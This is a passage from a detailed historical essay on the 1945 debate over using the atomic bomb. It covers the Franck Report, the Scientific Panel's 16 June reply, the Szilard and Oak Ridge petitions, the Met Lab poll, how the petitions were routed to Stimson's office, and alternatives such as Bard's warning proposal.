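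The Franck Report's underestimate of the first bombs' power was more damaging, because the report argued that such weak bombs might not break Japan's will to resist. Officials had better figures. Groves had told Stimson in April that the first bombs might already be as powerful as 20,000 tons of TNT. The Manhattan Project restricted what information its scientists could share, which may explain the difference.

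The Franck Report said only that it was uncertain whether Americans would approve of using the bomb if they understood its effects beforehand. The Gallup poll does not quite test that, because people answered as the war was ending in victory and knew little about radiation. Still, the committee seems to have misjudged a public that had already accepted the fire raids.

### The negotiations of 1946

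In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan to control atomic energy to a United Nations commission. An international authority would own or manage the dangerous parts of the industry, no country could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its bombs only after controls were working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted governments to ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks first, and neither side gave way.

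The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed mainly about who should take the first risk and whether foreigners could inspect Soviet industry. The committee's suggestions about ore and bookkeeping could not have settled either question. The committee believed that lack of trust was the main obstacle to an agreement. Chace's explanation, growing hostility between the former allies, would support that belief, as would Holloway's finding about how the Soviet leadership saw Hiroshima. But Stalin may have wanted his own bomb whatever the Americans did. In that case, the committee was wrong to think that every great power wanted an agreement, and a demonstration in the desert would not have produced one.

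The 1946 negotiations took place after the United States had bombed two cities, so they can't show how the Soviet Union would have responded to a demonstration. They do suggest that the chances of an agreement were poor even under better conditions. If the chances were poor, the committee advised keeping the bomb secret for as long as possible, but this would have gained little time because the Soviet Union already had the designs.

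## How did the Scientific Panel answer the dissenters?

Franck's committee never got a reply, but on 16 June 1945 the four physicists on the Scientific Panel sent Stimson a report that in effect answered it. They wrote that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They also wanted the government to tell the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before using it. On 21 June the Interim Committee reaffirmed its plan to use the bomb and agreed that Truman should tell Stalin about it. Truman used the bomb as planned but told Stalin very little.

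### Who asked for the advice

According to von Hippel and Yoshida (2016), in *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb’s power*, Stimson asked the panel for its collective view in response to the Franck Report. The U.S. Army's history of the decision (1957) also says that Stimson referred the dissent to the panel. Events were probably less orderly. In the note he attached to the Franck Report on 12 June, Compton already promised that the panel would consider it within days, so he knew of the request, or expected it, before Stimson could have read the report. The request may have come from Harrison, who handled much of the committee's business and later summarised the Franck Report for Stimson.

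The panel's report begins, "You have asked us to comment on the initial use of the new weapon." If that describes the request fairly, the four members were free to go beyond a demonstration and discuss warnings, targets or surrender terms, but they chose not to.

### What the panel knew about the war

"We didn't know beans about the military situation," Oppenheimer said in 1954, at a government hearing on whether he should keep his security clearance. The U.S. Army history quotes him as saying that the panel did not know whether Japan could be made to surrender by other means or whether an invasion was inevitable. The panel's four members thought the overriding considerations were saving lives in the war and the effect on the stability of the postwar world. Oppenheimer was speaking nine years later and under attack, but his account is supported by the Interim Committee's notes, which show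 nobody briefing the panel on Japan's likely behaviour.

Officials were arguing about these questions that month. Their plans called for landing on Kyushu and, five months later, on Honshu, Japan's largest island. General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the Army's forces in the Pacific, wanted to invade and called reliance on bombing alone an unproved formula. Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, believed sea and air power could defeat Japan without a landing.

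They also disagreed about Japanese politics. On 13 June, Joseph Grew, the acting secretary of state and a former ambassador to Tokyo, warned Truman that the war would last longer if the United States did not make clear what would happen to the emperor. The next day an Army planner, General George Lincoln, argued that softer terms might encourage Japan to bargain and prolong the war. Burr reproduces both papers. Nothing suggests that the panel saw either one. Truman did not review the invasion plans with his military chiefs until 18 June, two days after the panel reported.

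Officials who had better information than the panel disagreed with each other, so having it would not have given the panel an easy answer. But the panel's four members could have told Stimson that their advice depended on whether Japan would surrender without the bomb, and that they did not know whether it would. Oppenheimer said so in 1954, nine years after the bombs were dropped.

### Had its members read the Franck Report?

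Compton had certainly read the Franck Report, but the evidence that the other three had is weaker. Some accounts have Compton bringing copies to Los Alamos on 14 June, which would have left Fermi, Lawrence and Oppenheimer two days to read it. According to the U.S. Army history, the panel reported having studied the scientists' proposals carefully, but the panel's text of 16 June contains no such statement and does not name the Franck Report.

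The panel knew the main argument. It wrote that those who wanted a purely technical demonstration hoped to outlaw atomic weapons and feared that using them now would weaken the American position in later negotiations. This fairly summarizes half of the Franck Report, but the panel could have written it without reading the report. Compton could have told the others in conversation, and Szilard had made a similar case to Oppenheimer in Washington two weeks earlier.

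The panel did not mention the other half of the argument, which was the case for delay if international control was impossible. Perhaps three of the four members had not read the Franck Report closely, or they thought this argument too weak to need a reply. A careful reading probably would not have changed their minds, since they already understood the dissenters' main worry and still reached the opposite conclusion.

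### The text of 16 June

Compton and colleagues started from the view that the first use of the bomb should promote "a satisfactory adjustment of our international relations". They also recognised an obligation to the nation to use the weapons to help save American lives. In stating this obligation, they assumed that using the bomb would save lives, but whether it would depended on what Japan would otherwise do.

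The panel first recommended that, before using the weapons, the United States tell Russia, France and China, as well as Britain, that it had made considerable progress on them and might have them ready during the war. The United States should also say that it would welcome suggestions on how to cooperate so that the weapon improved international relations. Oppenheimer had given similar advice on 31 May, and Byrnes had opposed it. On this point the panel was closer to Bohr than Franck's committee was, because it wanted the United States to tell the Soviet government about the bomb before any public explosion. But the panel did not propose inspection or say what the United States would offer in return.

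The panel then reported that its colleagues were "not unanimous". Their proposals ranged from a purely technical demonstration to the military attack best designed to make Japan surrender. Supporters of an attack, the panel wrote, cared more about preventing war than about eliminating one particular weapon, and thought that military use would improve international prospects. The panel said it was "closer to these latter views". It gave no numbers for either side, and nobody had yet polled the scientists.

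Byers reads all this as restating the two complaints in Compton's covering note. That reading is right about the first complaint, which concerned American lives. The second, that without an attack the world would have no adequate warning of the next war, may lie behind the panel's remark about international prospects. The panel should have made this argument explicitly, because it was the best available reply to Franck. Even von Hippel and Yoshida, who are sympathetic to the dissenters, concede that holding the bomb back might not have created as strong a taboo against nuclear weapons as the horror of Hiroshima and Nagasaki did.

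The panel concluded that it could propose "no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war," which also answered a different question from the one Franck's committee had raised. As von Hippel and Yoshida point out, the panel changed the demonstration's intended audience from the Allies to the Japanese government. Wartime officials naturally wanted to know whether a demonstration would end the war, but one that failed to do so could still have helped the later negotiations on control. To refute the committee, the panel needed to argue that a surprise attack would do those negotiations little harm, but it only reported that some colleagues thought so.

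It also gave no reasons for doubting that a demonstration would work, although these four men were unusually well placed to estimate the chance of a dud. The phrase "direct military use" was vague enough to cover both Marshall's plan to begin with a naval base and a surprise attack on the centre of a city. Nothing the panel wrote ruled out the target the Interim Committee had already chosen.

### "No claim to special competence"

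In its last paragraph, the panel wrote that scientists had "no proprietary rights" over the use of atomic energy. It said they were among the few citizens who had been able to think about the problems atomic energy raised, but had "no claim to special competence" in solving the political, social and military ones.

This is hard to reconcile with the paragraph before it, in which the panel had just judged whether exploding a bomb in a desert would make the Japanese government surrender, and which alternatives were "acceptable". Both are political and military questions, unlike the technical question of whether the bomb would explode.

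A charitable reader could take the last paragraph as a warning to Stimson to treat the advice as the opinion of four thoughtful citizens. Franck's committee had claimed little more authority for itself. In the preamble that Byers quotes, it said it had a duty to speak because its members were acquainted with the science and had a "prolonged preoccupation" with the consequences.

In practice the disclaimer weakened only the dissenters' case. The government already intended to use the bomb, so Stimson would do what the panel recommended even if he ignored every scientist's political opinion. Franck's committee needed him to change course because of what scientists thought, and the panel had just told him that scientists had no special claim to be heard. If the panel had taken its own disclaimer seriously, it would have described what a demonstration could show and how it might fail, and let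 people who knew Japan judge the effect on Tokyo.

The four did not keep to the disclaimer for long. Two months later, their *Letter from the Scientific Panel of the Interim Committee* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) gave Stimson their opinions on the future of national security along with their technical forecasts.

### Differences among the four

Only Oppenheimer signed the report, and he signed "For the Panel". The report mentions disagreement among other scientists but not within the panel, where there was also some. Compton recalled in his memoir, as Byers notes, that Lawrence was reluctant and had to be persuaded. This is plausible, because Lawrence had probably suggested a demonstration himself on 31 May.

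Edward Teller, another Los Alamos physicist, went further. In a recollection on the Federation of American Scientists' website, he claimed that Oppenheimer had argued for immediate bombing so effectively that he won the "reluctant concurrence of his colleagues". Teller was not on the panel, heard this years later, and had testified against Oppenheimer in 1954, so his account adds little to Compton's. It is also unfair to call Compton reluctant, given the note he had sent Stimson four days before.

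Compton's politics were quite different from Franck's. Byers quotes a 1946 essay in which Compton proposed keeping the peace with a world police force, equipped with atomic bombs and spread across the earth. Byers says she cannot tell where Oppenheimer's sympathies lay. On 31 May he had argued for approaching the Russians, so the advice to inform the Allies probably owed much to him. But he seems never to have thought highly of a demonstration. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg 2002), an edition of the 1954 hearing, records his description of one: "Exploding one of these things as a firecracker over a desert". Yet he had told the Interim Committee to expect a tremendous visual effect.

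### The meeting of 21 June

The Interim Committee accepted the panel's view on a demonstration and reaffirmed its recommendation to attack early and without warning. This changed nothing, because Truman had already heard that recommendation two weeks before the panel wrote its report.

The panel's support was still useful to officials. Stimson quoted its conclusion in his 1947 defence of the bombings as evidence that the government had considered the alternatives. If the panel had recommended a demonstration, the committee would have had to overrule its own scientific advisers and explain why. It might well have done so, but it would have had to discuss the idea for longer than it had over lunch.

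The committee did change its mind about keeping the bomb secret from the Soviet Union, and now recommended that Truman tell Stalin about it at the coming Potsdam conference. Accounts differ on how much he was to say. Burr writes that the committee wanted Truman to inform Stalin about the atomic project, whereas OSTI says it advised him to mention preparations to use "a new kind of weapon". Neither account includes the panel's advice to tell France and China as well.

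At the same meeting the committee proposed revoking the clause of the Quebec Agreement that barred Britain and the United States from using the bomb without each other's consent. The members were willing to be more open with the Soviet Union but also wanted fewer limits on what the United States could do alone. Britain still gave its formal consent on 4 July.

### What Truman told Stalin

Stimson took the advice to the president. On 3 July, according to *The Franck Report and Its Critics*, he suggested telling Stalin that the bomb could become a force for peace with proper agreements. The next day he gave a fuller account to the Combined Policy Committee, which managed the atomic partnership with Britain and Canada. Its minutes (1945) show that he had advised Truman to "watch the atmosphere" at Potsdam and to raise the subject only if the Russians were being frank about other things. If Stalin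 then pressed for details, Truman could say he was not ready to go further.

Each version gave the Soviet government less to respond to than the panel had wanted:

| Date | Who | Message for the Soviet government |
|---|---|---|
| 16 June | Scientific Panel | The United States has made progress on atomic weapons, may use them in this war, and would welcome suggestions for cooperation |
| 21 June | Interim Committee | The United States is preparing to use a new weapon against Japan |
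| 4 July | Stimson, describing his advice to Truman | If the talks go well: work on atomic fission for war is well advanced, the United States will soon try to use a weapon, and if it works there must be talks on handling it for world peace |
| 24 July | Truman, to Stalin | The United States has a new weapon of unusual destructive force |

Truman did not tell Stalin that the weapon was atomic, and he did not mention international control or future talks. The War Department issued the order to bomb Japanese cities the next day. Stalin already knew about the project, so he learned mainly that the United States was still being evasive about it.

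The panel probably had some influence on the Interim Committee here. Within days of receiving the report, the committee reversed its position on a point that Byrnes had won on 31 May. But others had already begun to push for the change. Bush and Conant had long wanted more openness, and many scientists favoured informing Stalin, whatever they thought about using the bomb. Stimson also had his own reason. He said on 4 July that the United States would probably use the bomb within weeks of the conference, and that relations among the three Allies might suffer if Truman had met Stalin there without mentioning it.

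That reason required Truman only to say something, and a vague sentence was enough. The panel had wanted to start a conversation about the future, which would have required him to name the weapon and ask Stalin for a response. The panel could recommend this but could not insist on it, and there is no sign that anyone consulted the four physicists again before Truman spoke to Stalin.

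## What did the July poll and petition say, and where did they go?

The Scientific Panel had not told Stimson how many of its colleagues supported or opposed using the bomb, but petitions and a poll in July provided some numbers. At the Met Lab, 70 people signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. At Oak Ridge, 85 people signed petitions asking for a warning or a demonstration. In a poll of 150 Met Lab scientists, only 23 wanted to use the bomb in whatever way the military found most effective. These papers reached Stimson's office on 1 August. His staff filed them, and Truman never saw them.

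### The draft of 3 July

According to Gest's *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, Szilard guessed that a test was near when the Army suddenly banned telephone calls to Los Alamos from Chicago and Oak Ridge. By then he thought nobody could dissuade the government from bombing Japanese cities, but he wanted his petition to put scientists on record against it on moral grounds.

In the first version, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (1945), Szilard called atomic bombs "primarily a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities". He compared American fire raids on Japan with German raids on England, which Americans had condemned only a few years before. He ended by asking Truman to rule that the United States would not use atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war".

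The rest of the draft was less absolute than that request. In an earlier paragraph, Szilard wrote that the United States should not use the bomb "at least not unless" it announced its terms and gave Japan a chance to surrender. If Japan still refused, the country might have to re-examine its position. Read alone, the last line suggests that Szilard wanted Truman to rule out the bomb for the time being, whatever Japan did. But given the earlier paragraph, the "present phase" could be taken to end once Japan rejected the published terms.

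Szilard sent copies of the petition to colleagues at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos with a covering letter (Szilard, 1945, *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*). He explained that he had left out arguments from expediency because they would require a thorough analysis of the postwar world. He wrote that many Americans blamed individual Germans for failing to protest their government's acts, even though protest would have put their lives and liberty at risk. The scientists, he argued, risked only the displeasure of the project's leaders, and they also had a greater responsibility to speak because the public did not know that the bomb existed.

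### What changed by 17 July

The draft got 59 signatures at the Met Lab, though Szilard later remembered about 53. Some colleagues objected to the wording, so he rewrote it to attract more support. The final text, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. Even then, it asked him to decide in light of the petition's arguments and "all the other moral responsibilities which are involved".

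Szilard took out the line about annihilating cities and the criticism of American bombing. He added a warning that if rival powers had these weapons without any control, American cities would be in constant danger of sudden destruction. He argued that the American lead brought an "obligation of restraint", and that a country that violated it would find it harder to bring the weapon under control later.

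The new version was easier to sign because it didn't tell the president to do without a weapon he might need or accuse the Air Forces of copying the Germans. People who disagreed about timing could also support it. *Manhattan Project Scientists and the Use of the Atomic Bomb* (Kirstein, 2001) quotes a letter in which Szilard told Compton that some signers favoured early use, because a delay might look like an attempt to hide the American monopoly. Others feared an arms race with Russia if the United States revealed the bomb before deciding on a postwar policy. The petition gained only eleven names over the draft, so the new wording helped only a little.

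Kirstein argues that the two versions were very similar and that Compton was wrong to describe the first as an outright rejection of the bomb. He is right about the body of the draft, but Szilard considerably changed the closing request to the president. Kirstein also thinks that Szilard did not depart significantly from government policy. This is hard to accept for mid-July, when the Interim Committee's advice was still to attack as soon as possible without warning. It is more plausible for August, by which time the Potsdam Declaration had stated terms and Japan had not accepted them. An official could then have said that Truman had met Szilard's first condition, though Szilard could have replied that the terms were not detailed because they left the emperor's future open.

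Sources disagree about the number of signatures because Szilard collected them on nine copies of the petition, with between two and fourteen names on each. He repeatedly reported 67, and later writers give 68 or 69. The full list in the National Archives has 70 names, including Szilard's. Eugene Wigner signed, as did Walter Bartky, who had gone with Szilard to see Byrnes. Eleven signers had "junior" in their job titles, and many worked in biology or health. Kirstein counts ten women. Of the seven members of Franck's committee, only Szilard and J. J. Nickson signed. Franck did not, although people understood him to agree with Szilard.

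### The Oak Ridge petitions

Wigner took a copy of the petition to Clinton Laboratories in Oak Ridge. Eighteen scientists there signed a version dated 13 July that kept most of Szilard's draft but replaced the last paragraph. They wanted the United States to share responsibility with its allies, and to give Japan "convincing warnings" that it would use a new weapon if Japan refused to surrender.

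Another 67 people signed a different petition, which Howard Gest, a young chemist who signed it, prints in his memoir. They asked the government to describe and demonstrate the bomb before using it "without restriction", and to give Japan time to consider the consequences of refusing to surrender. They also said that the world should see a demonstration whatever happened in the war, so that public opinion could help keep the peace. More people might have signed, but military authorities stopped the circulation because, as the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History explains, a petition about using the bomb implied that the project had one.

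| Text | Signatures | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Met Lab draft, 3 July | 59 | No use in the present phase of the war |
| Met Lab final text, 17 July | 70 | No use unless Japan has refused detailed published terms; then a decision that weighs moral responsibilities |
| Oak Ridge, 13 July | 18 | Convincing warnings of a new weapon first, and responsibility shared with allies |
| Oak Ridge, second text | 67 | A description and demonstration first, then time for Japan to consider |
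| Oak Ridge counter-petition | 2 | No restrictions on use |

Without the draft and the counter-petition, the total is 155 signatures. This is probably why some historians say Szilard's petition alone had 155, and why Mitchell (2021), in *The First Nuclear Protest*, says it gained over 150.

All the versions asked that Japan be given a chance to surrender first, and Gest thinks they conveyed essentially the same message. But both Oak Ridge texts asked for more than Szilard had. As Kirstein points out, no version of Szilard's petition proposed a demonstration or a warning about the atomic bomb. Truman could have satisfied Szilard's first condition, but neither Oak Ridge group, by publishing his terms, waiting for a refusal and bombing a city without ever mentioning the weapon.

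The petition also provoked opposition. On 16 July George Parker, an Oak Ridge chemist, wrote to Compton in favour of using the bomb without warning. He hoped an impressive victory would help American diplomacy "tame the present hard-booted Russian ego". Parker and a colleague, D. S. Ballantine, also wrote a counter-petition, in which they claimed to share the feelings of people with sons and daughters fighting in the Pacific. They accused Szilard of endangering the project's security, and complained that if one such petition could pass through the laboratories, everybody would want to broadcast an opinion.

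The counter-petition, which Kirstein calls a smear, contained one good argument. Parker and Ballantine pointed out that Szilard would set aside his moral objection if the practical need were great enough, and they thought it already was. Their prediction that future generations would regard the bomb as an everyday weapon was less impressive.

### Teller and Oppenheimer at Los Alamos

No signatures from Los Alamos are known. Szilard had hoped that Edward Teller would circulate the petition there, but Teller told him he had decided to do nothing. In *Edward Teller’s Reply to Szilard’s Request*, Teller (1945) explained that he did not believe anyone could outlaw a single weapon. He thought the only hope was to get rid of war, and that people would first have to know the facts about the bomb. For that purpose, he wrote, "actual combat use might even be the best thing".

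Teller also denied that scientists should have a special voice in how the government used the bomb just because they happened to be the ones who had worked it out. He thought responsibility had to pass to the people as a whole, so the only cause he felt entitled to pursue was an end to secrecy. But the people could not take responsibility for a first attack they would hear about only afterwards. Teller admitted that he had worked on the bomb because the problems interested him, and said that no amount of protest would "save our souls". If Szilard ever convinced him that the work was wrong, he would quit but probably not protest.

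Many years later, Teller blamed Oppenheimer for talking him out of circulating the petition. He told an interviewer that Oppenheimer had argued that scientists knew too little to meddle in politics, and said he was ashamed of having given way. *Martian perspectives* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes a handwritten note that complicates this account. Teller sent it to Oppenheimer with a copy of his reply to Szilard, and wrote that he believed the reply agreed with Oppenheimer's views, "at least in the main points". Oppenheimer may well have spoken to Teller first, but the reply gives Teller's reasons at length and in a personal tone, and it does not read as if he privately agreed with Szilard.

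The copy of Teller's letter of refusal in Oppenheimer's papers is dated 2 July, a day before Szilard's draft petition, but another transcription gives 4 July. In the letter, Teller mentions a discussion with Szilard but not a petition, so he may have refused before seeing the text.

Gest concluded that Oppenheimer dissuaded Teller from circulating the petition but did not ban it, although some writers claim he did. News of it still spread at Los Alamos. Lilli Hornig, a chemist there, thought the petition was a good idea but believed the military had already made up its mind. Nobody knows how many of her colleagues would have signed it if it had been circulated there.

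### The Met Lab poll

Compton asked Farrington Daniels, who directed the Met Lab under him, to find out what its scientists thought about using the bomb. Mitchell says that Groves commissioned the poll. Groves may have suggested it to Compton, but Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, mentions only a letter from Compton.

Daniels took extracts from the letter to eight section chiefs and asked each to show them to some members of his group. Voters wrote down the number of the option closest to their view and put it in an envelope. Daniels then collected the extracts and had them destroyed. He did not poll the Patent Division or the Argonne Laboratory, which was an outlying site. About two-thirds of the remaining academic staff voted. JF Ptak Science Books (2008), a bookseller's history blog, says Daniels polled about 250 people, which would make the turnout 60 per cent.

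The question, which Foreign Policy In Focus' *If They’d Listened to the Scientists We Might Not Need to Observe* prints, was how to use "any new weapons that may develop" in the war with Japan. There were five options:

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the weapon in the militarily most effective way to bring prompt surrender at minimum human cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
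| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| 4. Make a public experimental demonstration but withhold military use | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the weapon as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

People on both sides could cite these results in their favour. The first three options all allowed full use eventually, and they received 131 of the 150 votes, or 87 per cent. But 127 people, or 85 per cent, did not choose the first option, the only one that allowed full use straight away. The 108 people who chose the second or third option, 72 per cent of the total, belong to both groups. They wanted to give Japan another chance to surrender and would have accepted full use if it did not.

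Mitchell reports that over 80 per cent favoured a demonstration for the Japanese. He seems to have combined the second, third and fourth options, which total 83 per cent. But the largest of these groups, the 69 people who voted for a military demonstration in Japan, may have wanted an attack.

The ballot did not define "military demonstration". Kirstein notes that the phrase could mean a limited attack on a military target that would kill few civilians, but people also used it as a euphemism for bombing military and civilian areas together. The ballot's second option contrasted a military demonstration with "full use", so many voters probably imagined something smaller than the destruction of a city, perhaps like the attack on a naval base that Marshall had suggested in May. But someone who expected one bomb on a war plant, followed by a new appeal to surrender, could have chosen the same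 option. On that reading, even the bombing of Hiroshima would count as a military demonstration, and the three days before the bombing of Nagasaki would count as Japan's new chance to surrender.

Which side had a majority depends on how these 69 votes are read. If a military demonstration meant bombing a city, 92 people, or 61 per cent, were willing to begin with something like the attack that took place. If it meant a strike on an isolated base, only the 23 who chose the first option were clearly willing to begin that way. The poll also left out surrender terms, Szilard's main condition, so none of its options matched his supporters' petition.

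On 23 July, according to JF Ptak Science Books, someone told Compton that Washington wanted his opinion. He replied that his vote was "with the majority" and that the bomb should be used, but "no more drastically than needed to bring surrender". No option had won a majority, so he presumably meant the military demonstration, which had the most votes. His answer was as vague about the target as the ballot was.

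The scientists probably voted on 12 July 1945. One transcription of Daniels's report dates the poll "Thursday afternoon, July 18", but 18 July was a Wednesday, and the nearest Thursdays were 12 and 19 July. JF Ptak Science Books places the poll before the New Mexico test of 16 July, so someone probably misread a 2 as an 8. If the vote was on 12 July, the scientists didn't yet know whether the plutonium bomb would work.

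### From Szilard to Stimson's office

Szilard's colleagues pressed him to send the petition through official channels, and he reluctantly agreed. He gave Compton six unsigned copies and a sealed envelope containing the signatures. He wanted to protect the signers' names, so he asked that only someone authorised to open the president's mail should open the envelope.

- 19 July: Szilard sends the petition to Compton.
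- 24 July: Compton sends it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy, with his own commentary.
- 25 July: Nichols sends it to Groves by military police courier, along with the Oak Ridge papers.
- 1 August: Groves's office delivers the papers to Stimson's office, and Harrison puts them in a secret file.

Compton kept the petition for five days, Nichols for one and Groves for seven. The War Department ordered the bombing of Japanese cities on the day Nichols forwarded the papers.

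Compton and Nichols both played down the dissent. Compton told Nichols that Szilard had failed to get signatures for a request not to use the bomb in the war. Kirstein thinks Compton almost certainly included the 3 July draft with the papers without Szilard's permission, which would have let readers in Washington see how far Szilard had retreated. Nichols wrote that, contrary to Szilard's hopes, the papers "generally support the present plans for use of the weapon". As evidence, he gave Groves the figures for the first two poll options, 15 and 46 per cent, and left out the other 58 votes. His claim was wrong about the petitions, because the plan was to attack without warning and all three groups of petitioners had set conditions.

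But Nichols recommended that Groves send the papers to the president "with the proper comments". He thought this would make it easier to keep scientists with political ideas within proper channels.

Gest believes that Groves delayed the papers on purpose. Groves could have said that he was waiting for Stimson, who had been at Potsdam. The museum says Stimson was still in Europe when the petition arrived. Gest says the same in one passage of his memoir, but in another he dates Stimson's return to 30 July, which fits Kirstein's account that Groves sent the papers after Stimson got back. But Harrison was in Washington throughout, and Groves could have given him the papers at once. Groves also knew how little time was left, since he expected the first bomb around 1 August.

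In a 1946 memorandum, Gordon Arneson, the Interim Committee's secretary, wrote that nobody had sent the papers on to the White House because the proper authorities had already settled the question of using the bomb, the scientists had been able to express their views through the Scientific Panel, and Truman was abroad. But the panel had reported a month before the petition and had said nothing about surrender terms. Truman's absence was a reason to send the papers to Potsdam or hold them until he returned on 7 August, by which time the bomb had destroyed Hiroshima. Arneson also described the petition as urging Truman not to use the bomb "in the present war", which was closer to the draft than to the text the 70 had signed.

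Compton and Daniels wrote in 1948 that the documents had gone to the White House. Arneson, who was in a better position to know, said that Truman had never seen them.

### Groves's search for evidence

Groves was already looking for a way to act against Szilard when the petition began to circulate. According to Mitchell, the FBI was following Szilard. On 4 July, the date of Szilard's covering letter, Groves wrote to Churchill's adviser Lord Cherwell, who had employed Szilard at Oxford before the war. He complained that Szilard had not cooperated wholeheartedly on security, and asked what Cherwell and Szilard had discussed in Washington in May 1943. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* (Dannen, 1995) prints the correspondence and explains that if Szilard had revealed anything secret, Groves could have charged him under the Espionage Act.

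Cherwell's reply of 12 July did not help Groves. Cherwell remembered Szilard worrying about an arms race and complaining about compartmentalisation. But he also remembered that when he asked about work that had grown out of their research at Oxford, Szilard refused to answer because he now worked for the American government. Cherwell wrote that Szilard's security was "good to the point of brusqueness".

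The letters show that Groves began looking for evidence at least a month before the bombings, not after them, as the museum says. The petition may not have been the reason, since Szilard had finished the draft only the day before and Groves had been trying to get rid of people like Szilard since at least May. In an interview, Groves (1963) dismissed the Chicago dissenters as less busy than the others, with time for "academic discussions".

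Security officials took an interest in the other signers too. Gest examined the envelope addressed to the president and found it torn open. After the war, officials compiled lists that classed signers as "Important" or "Not Important" and often recorded when they had left the project. In notes to the petition, Dannen concludes that officials probably used these lists to retaliate. Kirstein found evidence of continued monitoring but none of a purge. The museum says that few signers could continue in weapons work after the war, though some signers did not want to.

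### Keeping the petition secret

After the bombings, Szilard told the Manhattan Project that he intended to declassify the petition himself. An officer telephoned to say that Groves wanted it to be secret again. Szilard asked for the reasons in writing and received a three-page letter stamped "Secret". Its author said he could not know what was in Groves's mind, but assumed that Groves did not want readers to conclude that dissension inside the project might have slowed its work during the war.

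The petition contained no technical information, so keeping it secret served to avoid embarrassment. The Army released a censored version of the Franck Report in 1946, even though it discussed materials and production in some detail, but kept the petition secret for another twelve years. Gest dates its declassification to September 1958, and Mitchell to the early 1960s. The stamps on Szilard's covering letter cite an order of 27 September 1958, which an archivist seems to have applied on 3 November 1961, and this may explain the two dates.

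## Could a demonstration or another alternative have worked?

The Franck Report, the petitions and most of the votes in the July poll assumed that the government could try something else before destroying a city. By August 1945 a demonstration was feasible, and it would have delayed the attacks by days or weeks. A demonstration alone probably would not have made Japan surrender, because Japan's leaders barely agreed to surrender after two atomic bombings and a Soviet invasion. A warning combined with a promise about the emperor and news of the coming Soviet attack had a better chance, and one member of the Interim Committee suggested something close to that in June.

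### What people proposed at the time

Wellerstein (2015), in *Were there alternatives to the atomic bombings?*, rejects the usual defense of the bombings, that the alternative was a bloody invasion. He calls this a false choice that the people who made the bomb promoted after the war to answer their critics. Officials and scientists had raised most of the other options by the summer of 1945, but a few come mainly from later writers.

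| Alternative | Who raised it |
|---|---|
| Technical demonstration before observers | Bush and Conant in 1944; Lawrence, Franck's committee and 67 Oak Ridge petitioners in 1945 |
| Display over or near Japan | Mostly later writers, though the Scientific Panel may have discussed it |
| Specific warning before an attack | Marshall, Bard and 18 Oak Ridge petitioners; McCloy, by his own later account |
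| First strike on a military target | The Military Policy Committee in 1943; Marshall in May 1945 |
| Guarantee for the emperor | Grew, Stimson, McCloy and Churchill |
| Holding back the bomb until the Soviet Union attacked | Mostly later writers, though planners in 1945 expected Soviet entry to help |
| Blockade and bombing without an invasion | King |
| A longer pause after the first bomb | Later writers |

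The government could have tried several of these options, together or one after another. The options also had different purposes. Franck's committee intended its demonstration for the Allies, while most of the others were meant to end the war.

Truman's advisers came closest to discussing the alternatives with him on 18 June, when he reviewed the invasion plans. Teaching American History's *Minutes of Meetings held at the White House on Monday, June 18* (1945) show McCloy saying only that it was a good time to study how to bring out the influence of Japanese who opposed the war. McCloy later remembered also suggesting that the United States let Japan keep the emperor as a constitutional monarch and, if that failed, tell the Japanese about the bomb. By his account, Truman was interested, but Byrnes later rejected any deal. Burr notes another account, in which McCloy raised the subject by asking,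 "Why not use the bomb?" The minutes suggest that the bomb was discussed but don't record what was said, so it is hard to know how firmly McCloy argued for a warning.

### Bard's memorandum

Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the Navy, had not objected when the Interim Committee recommended an attack without warning. In *Memorandum on the Use of S-1 Bomb*, dated 27 June, Bard (1945) told Stimson he had felt since joining the programme that Japan should get a warning two or three days before the bomb was used. His main reasons were America's position as "a great humanitarian nation" and its people's sense of fair play.

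Bard also wrote that in recent weeks he had come to feel that the Japanese government might be looking for an opportunity to surrender. He suggested that after the Potsdam conference, American emissaries could meet Japanese representatives somewhere on the coast of China. They would explain Russia's position, give some information about the proposed use of atomic power, and pass on any assurances Truman cared to give about the emperor and about how the Allies would treat Japan after an unconditional surrender. Bard saw little to lose. He did not think anyone in the country could usefully estimate the plan's chances of success, and wrote that "the only way to find out is to try it out."

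Bard proposed telling the Japanese privately what would happen if they refused to surrender and what they could keep if they accepted. He did not propose a demonstration or ask Truman to give up the demand for unconditional surrender. His plan suited Japanese politics better than he could have known. Two weeks later, American codebreakers reported that the emperor wanted Soviet help in ending the war. The Japanese did not know that Stalin had already promised his allies to attack them, and Bard's emissaries could have told them that their main diplomatic hope was false.

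The plan had practical problems. The Potsdam conference did not end until 2 August, when the first bomb was almost ready, so talks in China would have delayed its use. Telling Japan about Soviet intentions could have deprived the Soviet army of surprise, and Stalin might have objected. The emissaries might also have found nobody with authority to negotiate. Japanese contacts with American intelligence officers in Switzerland that summer made little progress, and the Japanese government had not agreed on what terms it wanted.

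Harrison sent the memorandum to Stimson on 28 June. Historians disagree about whether Bard also appealed to Truman in person. Gar Alperovitz, a historian who argues that American officials knew they had alternatives to the bomb, cites evidence that Bard did and that Truman said he had already looked thoroughly into an advance warning. But according to Burr, Barton Bernstein notes that Bard later denied having met Truman and that the White House appointment logs support the denial. The logs might not include an informal conversation, but Bard had no obvious reason to deny one that would have reflected well on him. Bernstein is probably right, in which case there is no good evidence that Truman considered the proposal.

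### Testing the objections to a demonstration

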